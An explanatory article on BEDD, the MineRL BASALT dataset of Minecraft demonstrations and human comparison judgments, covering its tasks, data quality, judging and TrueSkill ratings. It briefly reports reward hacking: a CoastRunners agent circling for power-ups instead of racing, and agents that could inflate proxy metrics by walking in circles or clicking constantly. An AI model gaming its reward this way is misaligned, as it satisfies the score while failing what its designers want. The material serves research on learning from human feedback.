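# BEDD: the MineRL BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset

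## What is BEDD, and why was it made?

BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, is a public collection of human play and human judgments from the video game Minecraft. It was made to train and test AI agents on fuzzy tasks, where people can judge success but can't easily define it as a formula for a computer to maximise. The Demonstrations Dataset holds 13,928 videos of people doing four such tasks, with every key press and mouse movement. The Evaluation Dataset holds 3,049 comparisons, in each of which a judge watched two players, human or machine, attempt the same task from the same starting point and decided which did better. Supporting code lets researchers train a basic agent on the recordings, collect more judgments through a web page and redo the published analyses.

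*BEDD* introduced the dataset in December 2023 with an oral presentation in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Stephanie Milani, Anssi Kanervisto, Karolis Ramanauskas, Sander Schulhoff, Brandon Houghton and Rohin Shah wrote the paper. All six had worked on BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, which began as a competition at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. BASALT runs on MineRL, software that lets a program play Minecraft by receiving screen images and sending back keyboard and mouse actions.

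### The trouble with reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, a piece of code called the reward function scores the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. This works as long as the score reflects what the designer wants. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, the proposal for the first competition, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) describe an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent learned that it could raise its score by circling forever to collect power-ups, without ever finishing the race. They argue that training treats the reward function as a complete definition of correct behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wanted.

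More careful programming can only partly help, because nobody can list in advance all the situations in which an AI assistant should raise a concern before acting. In an example from the same proposal, Alice asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace and hasn't noticed that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably mention this before buying the necklace.

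Learning from human feedback is the general name for methods that give an agent other evidence of what people want. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the action the person took in each situation. A pairwise comparison is a judgment that one attempt was better than another, and it demands less of the person, who need not be able to do the task at all. Researchers often connect comparisons to rewards with a formula that Shah and colleagues suggested for simulating a human judge:

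$$P(\tau_1 > \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two attempts, R is the reward each one earned, and β measures how reliably the judge prefers the better one. At β = 0, the judge chooses at random. A researcher can also use the formula in reverse, searching for the R that makes a set of real judgments most probable. The result is a reward model, which is used in place of the reward function that nobody could write.

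People can also give an agent corrections, which might help it learn, according to the competition's page on its host platform, AIcrowd (2021). The organisers' first behavioural cloning agent did not seem to learn that it should make a waterfall, because people in the recordings spend most of their time walking over hills and very little pouring water. A person watching the agent could point out when it should have emptied its bucket.

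By 2021 there were many such methods but, in the organisers' view, no good benchmark for testing them. A typical study took a standard reinforcement learning benchmark, hid the rewards while the agent learned from people, then used them to score the result. That score is misleading when the environment's own rules steer the agent towards the goal. Milani and colleagues point out that in some Atari games a player who does anything other than the intended thing dies and starts again, so agents driven purely by curiosity do well without ever seeing a reward. VentureBeat's report on the 2021 launch gave the example of Breakout, where a good score may mean only that the agent has learned not to die. The proposal gives a starker example from Hopper, a simulated robot. An imitation method that initially gave the same reward, log 2, for every action in every state still reached a score of 1000, about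 a third of an expert's, because an agent can get much of a good score in Hopper just by surviving.

Minecraft contains no such hints. People build, farm, fight and explore in it as they please, so an agent that knows only how to stay alive has learned very little about which of these its designer wants it to do.

The organisers also meant the tasks to test their premise that reward functions are hard to specify. In a 2021 discussion of *BASALT* on the forum LessWrong, one of them argued that if this is as hard as people in AI safety say, there should be tasks on which people fail to do it even when allowed to try. Entrants could therefore write any rewards or rules they liked, provided they extracted nothing from the simulator beyond what the environment supplied, mainly screen images. A commenter objected that making a waterfall looked simple enough for hand-written rules, which would then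 be no use on harder tasks. The organiser was somewhat worried about this but still expected such rules to fall short. The results partly supported both of them. The winning teams of 2021 and 2022 both combined hand-written rules with learned components, but neither team's agent matched human players.

### The tasks

Each of the four tasks consists of a short description in English and a starting point in a Minecraft world. Milani and colleagues reprint the instructions given to the paid players who recorded the demonstrations, and these are the best guide to which parts of the tasks are fuzzy.

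In FindCave, which the organisers intended as the easy task, the player starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a natural cave without digging down from the surface. People recognise a cave when they are standing in one, but there is no simple rule that a program seeing only pixels can use to decide whether a dark patch is a cave. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that the winning team trained an image classifier on about 82,000 human-labelled pictures to tell caves, mountains, animals, water and other scenery apart.

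MakeWaterfall also involves aesthetic judgment. The player starts in steep hills with two buckets of water and has to build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the last view before the player ends the attempt counts as the picture. Agents in 2021 ended an attempt by throwing a snowball, and the judges' instructions in 2022 still mention one, but the people who recorded the demonstrations quit from the menu. A program with access to the game's internals could perhaps check for falling water, but a viewer has to judge whether the waterfall is beautiful and the angle is good.

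Most of the requirements for CreateVillageAnimalPen are easier to check. The player has to build a fenced pen with a gate beside a village house and lure at least two animals of a single kind into it. The player must also avoid harming the village, but the instructions only give examples of harm, such as taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. The player may reshape the ground to make room for the pen, so it is a matter of judgment when landscaping becomes damage.

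In BuildVillageHouse, which the organisers expected to be the hardest task, players must build a new house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and again without doing harm, then turn slowly to show the walls and roof. Village styles vary with the surrounding landscape. According to the instructions, players need not copy a neighbouring house exactly, and slight deviations within the style are more interesting. This rules out the obvious way to program a reward, which would be to measure similarity to the existing houses.

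The benchmark has a fifth task, ObtainDiamondShovel, which has a clearly defined reward, unlike the fuzzy tasks. The agent earns a reward each time it obtains the next item in the chain of materials and tools that leads to a diamond shovel. BEDD contains no demonstrations of this task. Milani and colleagues include it so that researchers can test ideas quickly without human judges and check learned reward models against a known reward.

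### From competition to dataset

Seven members of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, helped launch the first competition in July 2021, according to CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021). Shah and colleagues had aims well beyond Minecraft, arguing in their proposal that lawmakers cannot define "fair" or "safe" in code but could require developers to train systems to match what a reasonable person means by those words. They also saw learning from people as a natural approach to value alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue human objectives instead of badly specified ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $70,000 for the competition under its programme on risks from advanced AI.

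The 2021 entrants received 40 to 80 demonstrations per task as training data. Both parts of BEDD, however, come from the 2022 edition, which the organisers changed substantially. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022), agents now had to use the same screen and controls as a person, including opening the inventory and dragging items with the mouse, and entrants could start from pretrained models. The announcement also offered $100,000 for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks.

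The most important of those models was VPT, short for Video PreTraining, which OpenAI had released that June. The internet is full of Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the player pressed, so behavioural cloning can't use them directly. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) recorded contractors playing the game and used 1,962 hours of the recordings to train a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They used that model to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained VPT on the labelled video by behavioural cloning. VPT learned to chop down trees and build a crafting table without any reward. Entrants in 2022 therefore began with an agent that could already move around in Minecraft, and they had to work out how to direct it. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*,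 count 504 submissions that year, against 271 in 2021.

The Demonstrations Dataset was the training material for these entrants. The Evaluation Dataset contains the videos and judgments from November 2022 to January 2023, when judges compared the finished agents to rank them. The 2021 retrospective had warned that scores based on comparisons are meaningful only within the group of agents compared, so results from one year give little information about the next. Keeping the old videos and judgments lets a researcher compare a new agent with the same opponents and collect only the additional comparisons. Milani and colleagues also wanted firmer rules. They note that many earlier claims to have solved MineRL's diamond-mining task had relied on access to hidden game information, heavy built-in human knowledge or a simplified version of the game.

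OpenAI paid for the demonstrations, with a budget of $10,000 for the hired players. Microsoft, the company Encultured AI and the FTX Future Fund Regranting Program (a grant scheme tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX) paid for the judgments, which cost $14,849 to collect, and for prizes and computing. The paper's acknowledgments also list AI Journal as a supporter of the competition and its data.

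### BEDD and MineDojo

*BEDD* identifies MineDojo, a Minecraft framework that appeared between the two BASALT competitions, as the most similar work. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gathered more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos totaling 33 years, roughly eight hundred times the length of BEDD's demonstrations. It also defined 1,560 "creative" tasks, which have no simple test of success, while BASALT has four such tasks.

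Milani and colleagues defend the smaller collection on the grounds of quality. Experienced players recorded it on one version of Minecraft with consistent settings, while scraped video includes streamers' faces, altered graphics, modified rules and footage that isn't Minecraft. VPT supports their point that scraped video takes work to clean. Baker and colleagues started with about 270,000 hours of web video and kept about 70,000 after filtering. But VPT also shows that scraped video can train a capable agent once it is cleaned and labelled, and BEDD's example code builds on VPT, so the two kinds of data seem complementary.

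MineDojo also differs from BEDD in how it scores attempts. It gives a yes or a no, whereas BEDD's judges say which of two attempts was better and answer further questions, for example about the location of a waterfall or the style of a house. For creative tasks, MineDojo's yes or no comes from a learned model that produces a graded score and then applies a cut-off. The model needs no human judges once it is trained. Fan and colleagues tested it on finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet, with 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each, and its verdicts almost perfectly matched people's. None of these tasks calls for much taste, so the result is only weak evidence about whether such a model could pick the more beautiful of two waterfalls.

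## What do the demonstrations contain, and how reliable are they?

The argument for a small collection like BEDD depends on the quality of its recordings. Milani and colleagues describe each episode, meaning one attempt at a task from start to finish, as a sequence of images and actions:

$$\tau = [s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_N, a_N], \qquad a_t = [K_t, M_t]$$

Here s is the 640 × 360 pixel colour image the player saw at one moment, and a is what the player did at that moment. K is the state of the keyboard, and M is the state of the mouse, which also controls where the player looks. A new image and action follow every twentieth of a second, which is how often Minecraft updates its world.

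Each recording has a video file and a text file with one line of actions per frame. According to Baker and colleagues' notes on OpenAI's Minecraft data, contractors played in a larger window, at 720p, and OpenAI shrank the images to save space. OpenAI also disabled the options screen so that nobody could change the brightness or other graphics settings.

| Task | Videos | Episodes | Hours | Size (GB) | Mean episode (seconds) | "Success" rate |
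|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 5,466 | 91 | 165 | 60 | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 4,176 | 97 | 175 | 84 | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 2,708 | 89 | 165 | 119 | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 778 | 85 | 146 | 391 | 92% |
| Total | 13,928 | 13,128 | 361 | 651 | 99 | 95% |

The demonstrations contain 26 million frames, which at 20 frames a second last 1.3 million seconds, or about 361 hours. The four tasks have similar amounts of footage but very different numbers of attempts, with seven attempts to find a cave for every attempt to build a house.

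The 2022 competition report by Milani and colleagues gives a much higher figure, "over 600h" of demonstrations. Neither paper explains the difference. The smaller figure fits the other evidence better, since the budget was $10,000 and 600 hours at the contractors' rate of $20 an hour would have cost $12,000, although some organisers also made recordings. The larger figure may come from confusing hours with gigabytes, since the demonstrations take up 651 GB, but this is a guess.

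*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) used 2,541 hours of the recordings that OpenAI's contractors made for VPT, about seven times as much as the 361 hours in BEDD.

### Who made the recordings

Twenty contractors recorded gameplay for BEDD between April and July 2022, and three of BASALT's organisers added their own recordings. The contractors had first signed up through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to play Minecraft while talking about what they were doing. The advertisement did not ask for experience of the game, but people without it soon dropped out. By the time the BASALT work began, all the contractors had worked on other Minecraft datasets and knew the recording software. The organisers did not ask them to narrate the BASALT tasks and decided not to release any speech the software picked up.

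For each task, the contractors received a short written brief and a link to an example video. They had three minutes to find a cave, five to make a waterfall, five to build and fill an animal pen, and twelve to build a house. Under the house brief, they were to spend less than ten minutes on construction, which left time for a tour of the house at the end.

Players given the same written brief may still play differently. Baker and colleagues warn that the answer to one contractor's question could change how another contractor behaved, and they published only the prompts and the major clarifications. With just 23 players, one person's misunderstanding can affect a noticeable share of a task's demonstrations. The organisers collected no demographic information, so researchers can't study how the players' backgrounds influenced their play.

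### What the 95% success rate measures

An episode counts as a success if the player ended it by pressing the ESC key and quitting from the menu. Otherwise, the number of frames indicates how it ended. A FindCave episode with about 3,600 frames reached the three-minute limit, and a shorter one ended when the player died. The success rate therefore does not measure whether players found a cave or built a house, and Milani and colleagues did not watch the whole dataset to check.

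BEDD lists some odd cases, which show that the rule for counting successes makes mistakes in both directions. In one FindCave episode, the player quit after less than two seconds, probably by misclicking, and this counts as a success. A filter for very short episodes would remove it, but would also remove another episode in which the player found a cave and quit in under three seconds.

In 67 other FindCave episodes, the player found and explored a cave, then came out and went looking for more instead of quitting. These episodes make up roughly a sixth of the task's failures, even though the player had done the difficult part.

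These 67 episodes probably came from one person, because all their file names begin with the alias "shabby-pink-molly". OpenAI's file names start with the contractor's alias, followed by a session number, the date and the time, according to *Contractor Demonstrations*, a copy of the VPT recordings on the hosting site Hugging Face. The shared alias makes the episodes easy to find and remove. It also suggests that researchers looking for other mistakes should compare the players with one another.

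These 67 episodes are 1.2% of FindCave episodes, but if each one ran to the time limit, they contain nearly 4% of the footage. An average FindCave episode has about 1,200 frames, and only the last few show the player's decision to stop. A model trained by behavioural cloning has to learn from those few frames that being in a cave means the task is over, but these 67 episodes show players standing in a cave and carrying on.

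Other problems are rarer:

- In several MakeWaterfall episodes the player finished the waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out. One of them did so for three minutes.
- One player spent a FindCave episode making stone tools and playing normally.
- Another fell into a ravine and died within five seconds of starting.
- One FindCave video runs past the three-minute limit, but its action file covers only 20 seconds, so most of the images have no matching actions.

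Milani and colleagues put the total at less than 1% of all episodes and doubt that it would affect training, though they still advise researchers to remove these episodes or check them more carefully. They found them by sorting the data on various measures and looking at the extremes, which can only catch attempts that are unusual in length or activity. A house in the wrong style, or a pen full of animals taken from a villager, could look ordinary by those measures. The figure therefore covers only known outliers, and the share of attempts that failed in less obvious ways could be higher. The 95% is closer to a measure of how often players were satisfied with their own work, which is still decent evidence when the players are experienced.

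### Putting episodes back together

The recording software started a new file every five minutes, which is why the table has 800 more videos than episodes. FindCave has a three-minute limit, so each of its episodes fits in one file. The waterfall and animal-pen tasks have five-minute limits, but some episodes ran over by up to three seconds and produced a very short second file. House-building episodes could last twelve minutes and span three files, and they account for 621 of the 800 extra videos.

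Anyone who needs whole episodes has to work out which files belong together, and Milani and colleagues found no completely reliable way to do it. Different episodes sometimes have the same identifier in their file names, and the times in the names are not always exactly five minutes apart. An ESC press might mark the end of an episode, but players also use ESC to close their inventory. A loading screen at the start of a video suggests a new episode, but a few episodes are missing their first five minutes.

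Their solution was to join two files when all of these conditions hold:

- the first file is exactly five minutes long;
- the player did not press ESC in it while no inventory or other menu was open;
- both files have the same identifier.

The rule can still wrongly merge two episodes, for example when the first ends at exactly five minutes, the player ran out of time, and the next episode has the same identifier. Milani and colleagues checked the first frame of every video in the resulting split and found an error rate below 1%.

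They published the result as one list per task. For each episode, the list gives its files, its number of frames, whether it ended with an ESC press and whether a saving error left it incomplete. They recommend using these lists whenever episode boundaries matter. A recording that should be continuous may still have a gap, because network errors during uploading lost some segments of OpenAI's contractor recordings, according to Baker and colleagues.

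### Encoding, cleaning and splits

The videos also differ in ways people can't see. About 88% use one profile of H.264, a common video compression format, and most of the rest use another. Most have a bitrate of about 4 megabits per second, but a few are far above or below that. Milani and colleagues think the contractors' different computers caused these differences.

Milani and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm might detect differences between recordings that a viewer wouldn't notice. This variety could make a model more robust, but it could also bias the training data. For example, if one player's computer compressed video in an unusual way, a model could learn to associate the compression marks with that player's habits. Milani and colleagues don't report an experiment on whether this happens.

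BEDD contains the demonstrations exactly as the contractors recorded them, and any filtering is left to users. It also has no recommended split into training and test data. This matters little for the benchmark's final evaluation, in which agents play in reserved Minecraft worlds. But if researchers want to measure how well a model predicts human actions in recordings it hasn't seen, they have to choose their own test recordings, which makes their results hard to compare.

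Splitting by file would be a mistake, because the first five minutes of a house build could end up in the training data and the rest in the test data. For the VPT recordings, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* kept each five-minute chunk entirely on one side of a 90/10 split. BEDD's episodes are longer, so they should be split by whole episode, or by contractor if the aim is to test a model on people who don't appear in its training data.

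### Rough measures of progress

The recordings have no reward attached, so Milani and colleagues suggest simple measures that researchers can track while training an agent, such as episode length. They also use episode length to measure a task's difficulty, because the players were experienced. On average, players took six and a half minutes to build a house, two to build an animal pen and one to find a cave. An agent whose attempts are much shorter or longer may be doing something wrong, but matching the average doesn't necessarily mean it did the task well.

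The other measures are based on the player's inputs. The number of frames with a movement key pressed approximates distance travelled, and the number of right clicks approximates blocks placed. People made about 180 right clicks when building a house and between 20 and 40 in the waterfall and animal-pen tasks. These numbers are most useful for spotting failure, such as an agent that never moves when it should be looking for a cave or places no blocks when it should be building a pen.

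Both measures are crude. A player walking into a wall presses a movement key without moving, and longer episodes contain more key presses, so Milani and colleagues suggest that movement per frame might work better. They also say that right clicks otherwise only open crafting tables and chests, but players in these tasks right-click to empty buckets and open gates too.

Better measures may exist in files that OpenAI hasn't released. The sample record that Baker and colleagues give for the VPT recordings includes the player's position, inventory, distance walked in centimetres and how often the player used each item. For BASALT, they removed any information that the competition's rules did not allow and promised to upload the unmodified files after the competition. In April 2025, more than two years after it had ended, their notes still said they would upload them. If the removed information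 includes distance walked and item use, the full files would give researchers a direct record of walking and building.

Milani and colleagues warn against training an agent to maximise any of these measures, because an agent could easily exploit them. It could walk in circles to raise its movement count, or right-click constantly without building anything, which would be the same problem as with the CoastRunners boat.

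### Licence and availability

Both parts of BEDD are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the data, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Evaluation Dataset is a zip file with a permanent identifier on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. The Demonstrations Dataset is on an OpenAI server, without a permanent identifier. Researchers download it through four index files, one per task, which list the recordings.

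In April 2025, OpenAI's notes still linked to all four index files, which is the latest sign that the demonstrations were available. This doesn't prove that every video was still there, or that the links work in late 2026. The copy on Hugging Face can't replace them because it covers the VPT recordings, not the BASALT ones.

According to minerllabs' *The MineRL Python Package* (2019), the download sites for the first MineRL dataset, which is separate from BEDD, were down by June 2024, and the maintainers put copies of the main recordings on Zenodo. Researchers who depend on BEDD's demonstrations would be wise to keep their own copy, which the licence also allows them to publish.

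## How were the human judgments made, and what do they show?

The demonstrations have no scores, and the number of key presses doesn't show whether a house is good. BASALT relies on human judges to assess quality, and their decisions make up the Evaluation Dataset.

### One judgment from start to finish

The judges worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do short online jobs for a fixed fee. A worker who accepted the BASALT job went to a web page on AIcrowd, where software picked one of the four tasks at random and then picked two players for the worker to compare.

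For CreateVillageAnimalPen, for example, the page showed judges the task description, the two videos side by side, and examples of good attempts with explanations. Both videos came from the same seed, so neither player had an easier village to work in.

The worker first answered six factual questions about the players, such as whether each had harmed the village, closed the pen, put at least two animals of the same type in it, or included a gate. Next, the worker compared the players on four points, answering left, right, draw or "N/A" for each: the pen's location, how well they searched for animals, how well they penned them, and how human they seemed. Finally, the worker decided which player was better overall, or called a draw, and gave reasons in at least 100 characters. The reasons in the dataset total 114,070 words, about 37 per judgment.

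Judges were told in the instructions that the detailed questions might help them reach an overall verdict. This probably made the verdicts better informed, but it may also have influenced them. Four of the seven comparative questions for FindCave are about how the player moved and searched, so judges may have given more credit for sensible searching than they would have without the questions.

| Task | Comparisons | Answers per comparison | Comparison points | Draws | Mean time (seconds) |
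|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 9 | 6,498 | 28% | 300 |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 7 | 4,774 | 31% | 296 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 11 | 10,054 | 44% | 320 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 9 | 6,579 | 44% | 375 |
| Total | 3,049 | | 27,905 | 37% | 323 |

Milani and colleagues describe the dataset as having 27,905 comparison points. They get this number by counting every answer on every form except the written reasons:

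$$722 \times 9 + 682 \times 7 + 914 \times 11 + 731 \times 9 = 27{,}905$$

Only 3,049 of these are overall verdicts. All the answers on a form come from one person judging one pair of videos, so for statistical purposes the dataset is much closer to 3,000 independent judgments than to 28,000.

### The judges and their pay

Only Mechanical Turk workers with at least 10,000 completed jobs and an acceptance rate of 99% could see the job. They then took a short multiple-choice test on Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player and which items a player can eat. To pass, they had to get 65% of the checkboxes right. Someone ticking boxes at random would get about half right, so passing shows only a basic familiarity with the game. The instructions also required at least five hours of play, but apparently no one checked this.

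The written reasons helped catch careless work. In their report on the 2022 competition, Milani and colleagues say they removed 417 answers, 12% of the total, after finding problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text, which left 3,049 answers from 65 workers. The public release includes the rejected answers and a list of the workers who gave them, so researchers have to filter the data themselves but can choose a different filter.

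About ten workers gave more than 100 judgments each, and the most active one gave a tenth of the total. At least a third of the judgments therefore reflect the preferences of about ten people.

The organisers paid $3.75 per judgment, expecting each to take 15 minutes, which would be $15 an hour. Workers took about five minutes, so they earned almost $44 an hour. The total cost was $14,849, or $4.87 per usable comparison.

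Five minutes is a short time for this task. Watching two house-building demonstrations of average length would take 13 minutes, but judges spent just over six minutes on an average house-building comparison, including answering the questions and writing their reasons. Unless most agents quit early, many judges must have skipped through the videos or sped them up, and they had a reason to hurry because they were paid a fixed fee per judgment. A judge who skims can still see whether there is a house at the end, but could easily miss a player damaging a farm halfway through.

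### Turning verdicts into ratings

The organisers used the overall verdicts to rate the players with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching opponents in online games. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel represent what is known about a player's skill as a bell curve. Its mean, μ, is the best estimate of the player's skill, and its standard deviation, σ, is the uncertainty of that estimate. A player's performance in a match varies around their skill with a standard deviation of β. The player who performs better wins, unless the two performances are within a set margin of each other, which makes the match a draw.

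After each match, TrueSkill raises the winner's mean, lowers the loser's and reduces the uncertainty about both. When draws are impossible, the update for a winner w and a loser l, following *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is:

$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,w(t)\right]$$

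$$c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2}, \quad t = \frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{c}, \quad v(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \quad w(t) = v(t)\,[v(t) + t]$$

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. The value of v is large when the lower-rated player wins, so a surprising result moves the ratings further.

Take two new players, each with a mean of 25 and a deviation of 8.33, and set β to 4.17:

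- c is √(2 × 4.17² + 2 × 8.33²), or about 13.18.
- The means are equal, so t is 0, v is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.798, and w is 0.798² = 0.637.
- The means move by (8.33² / 13.18) × 0.798, or about 4.2, which puts the winner at 29.2 and the loser at 20.8.
- Both deviations fall to √(8.33² × (1 − 0.4 × 0.637)), or about 7.2.

According to the documentation for trueskill, a Python version of the system, a player's real skill lies within two standard deviations of the mean with 95% confidence. That range is about 15 to 44 for the winner and 6 to 35 for the loser. The ranges overlap so much that one match is weak evidence of which player is better, which is why the organisers needed thousands of judgments.

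### Why not Elo?

Elo, the rating system used in chess, is simpler. It gives each player a single number, and the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2020), in *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games*, note the criticism that Elo may handle uncertainty badly because it assumes the same variance in skill for everyone. The World Chess Federation compensates for this by letting newcomers' ratings change up to four times as fast as those of top players.

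TrueSkill makes this adjustment automatically. Shah and colleagues report that a typical entry in the 2021 competition finished with a deviation of about 0.7. If a new player beat an opponent with that deviation, and both had a mean of 25, the new player would gain 5.4 points and the opponent would lose 0.04. This suits a benchmark in which new agents face old ones whose ratings have settled.

Milani and colleagues also prefer TrueSkill because it can handle matches between more than two players, but the 2022 judges only compared two at a time. In Herbrich and colleagues' tests on one-against-one matches from the video game Halo 2, TrueSkill was only slightly better than Elo at predicting results, picking the wrong winner 32.4% of the time compared with Elo's 33.2%. The difference was larger when each system predicted the matches that the other rated closest, with TrueSkill wrong in 31% and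 Elo in 41%.

The organisers also used the ratings to choose which players to compare next, picking the pairs that would reduce uncertainty most. As Herbrich and colleagues explain, the most informative match is the one whose result is hardest to predict. Comparing an expert with an agent pressing random keys would mostly waste the $3.75 spent on it. Raw win rates in the Evaluation Dataset can therefore mislead, because strong players will tend to have met stronger opponents than weak players have.

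### The 2022 scores

Ratings on different tasks can have different spreads, so the organisers put them on a common scale before averaging them:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)}$$

Here x is a player's mean rating on a task, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the players' ratings on it. The minimum of 1 prevents division by a tiny s, which would turn noise into large differences in score if all the agents behaved alike.

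| Task | Human2 | Human1 | GoUp | UniTeam | BC-Baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | -0.43 | -1.80 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | -0.10 | -0.23 | -1.29 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | -0.19 | -1.14 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | -0.42 | -1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | -0.32 | -1.35 |

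The dataset covers 17 players: 13 competition entries, the organisers' BC-Baseline, a random agent and two people. A score of zero means average for this group, not that an agent achieved nothing, so GoUp's 0.73 doesn't mean it was 30% as good as Human2.

GoUp, which combined hand-written rules with image recognition, won the competition mainly through its waterfalls and houses. UniTeam, which copied human actions from similar moments in the demonstrations, did better at finding caves. (The text of the 2022 report gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09. Its four task scores add up to 2.91, so this is probably a misprint of the total.)

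GoUp beat UniTeam by 0.60, but UniTeam beat the third-placed team, voggite, by only 0.07, a difference too small to be reliable. After the 2021 competition, in which 0.12 separated the top three teams, Shah and colleagues thought that repeating the evaluation could plausibly have changed the order of those teams.

Both human players co-wrote the *BEDD* paper and knew the tasks and what the judges would look for, so their scores represent well-informed experts, not typical Minecraft players. With only two players, it is also unclear where "human level" begins, since Human2 beat Human1 by 0.58 at finding caves. The main result still holds, because GoUp scored 1.44 below the weaker player. In 2022, the best agent was much closer to the baseline than to either person.

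### Draws

Judges called a draw in 28% of FindCave comparisons and 44% of animal pen comparisons. Milani and colleagues put the 2021 rate at 80%, but the 2021 report they cite doesn't contain that figure. They welcome the drop because a decision for one side is more informative than a draw, but they warn that the change of judges may have caused it. In 2021, a small group of hired contractors made the comparisons, and the acknowledgments in that year's report list eight people for this work.

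The 2022 comparisons also included two people and a random agent, none of whom appear on the 2021 leaderboard, and judges should find it easy to tell an expert from almost any agent. The new agents were also better at moving around and placing blocks. The draw rate alone is weak evidence of progress between the two years, because any of these changes could have affected it.

A draw can also mean that both players succeeded or that both failed. On some detailed questions, judges were instructed to choose "draw" when neither player had found a cave or made a waterfall. Since even the best agents were poor at building pens and houses, many of the draws in those tasks were probably between two failures. The verdicts alone don't distinguish shared failure from shared success, but the judges' written reasons should.

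### What the detailed questions add

GoUp's results on the waterfall task show what an overall score can hide. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp made waterfalls at nearly the human rate but did badly on every other question about the task, including whether it chose a good location and took a good picture. The judges' answers show that it had learned the part of the task that is easy to define but was still poor at the fuzzy part. A program that checked only for falling water would have rated GoUp almost as highly as the human players.

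In FindCave, GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at heading for places likely to have caves, but struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was at fault. This detail is more useful to a developer than a score of 0.31 because it indicates which component to fix first.

None of the agents outperformed the human players on any of the detailed questions. Milani and colleagues suggest using the Random agent to check whether answers are sensible, since it should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village. An agent that achieves nothing will usually leave the village intact, so a good score for harmlessness means little without some success at the task.

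According to the BEDD paper, the detailed scores come from the 394 comparisons between two of the six players in the table above. If these were evenly spread, each player appeared about 33 times per task. That is enough to show large differences, such as the one between GoUp's pictures and a person's, but not small ones.

The question about which player seemed more human is especially hard to interpret. Milani and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what kind of human, and beginners and experts play very differently. A clumsy agent might seem human to a judge imagining a beginner.

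### The tone of the written reasons

Milani and colleagues also used software to label each judge's reasons as positive, neutral or negative in tone.

| Player | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human2 | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| Human1 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| GoUp | 74% | 8% | 19% |
| UniTeam | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| BC-Baseline | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Random | 63% | 8% | 28% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text has the neutral and negative columns swapped for all six players. Its similar table of results by task has them swapped for FindCave. The appendix must be right about FindCave, because only its figures reproduce the paper's statistical test result.

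The software rated each reason as a whole, although the text describes two players, and its label counted equally for both. In one example from the paper, the judge wrote that the left player had met all the requirements while the right player did nothing and behaved like a bot. For Random, the player that pressed keys at random, 63% of the reasons were positive, but these may be mostly praise for its opponents.

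Tone is therefore a poor measure of skill. In the statistical tests, the two people differed significantly from the agents, but no two agents differed significantly from each other, not even GoUp and Random, whose TrueSkill scores are more than two points apart. Milani and colleagues suggest that judges may also have been polite because they knew they were ranking players in a competition.

It is also unclear which comparisons the analysis covers. Milani and colleagues say it covers the same 394 comparisons as the detailed scores, but BC-Baseline's exact percentages fit a total of 411. The percentages therefore seem to cover each player's comparisons with all opponents, and the detailed scores could too.

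Tone also varied by task. About 80% of the reasons for FindCave were positive, compared with 57% for the animal pen. Milani and colleagues suggest that judges had more successes to write about in the easier tasks and more flaws to point out in the harder ones. This is plausible, and if it is right, tone roughly indicates how hard a task was for the whole group.

### Would other judges agree?

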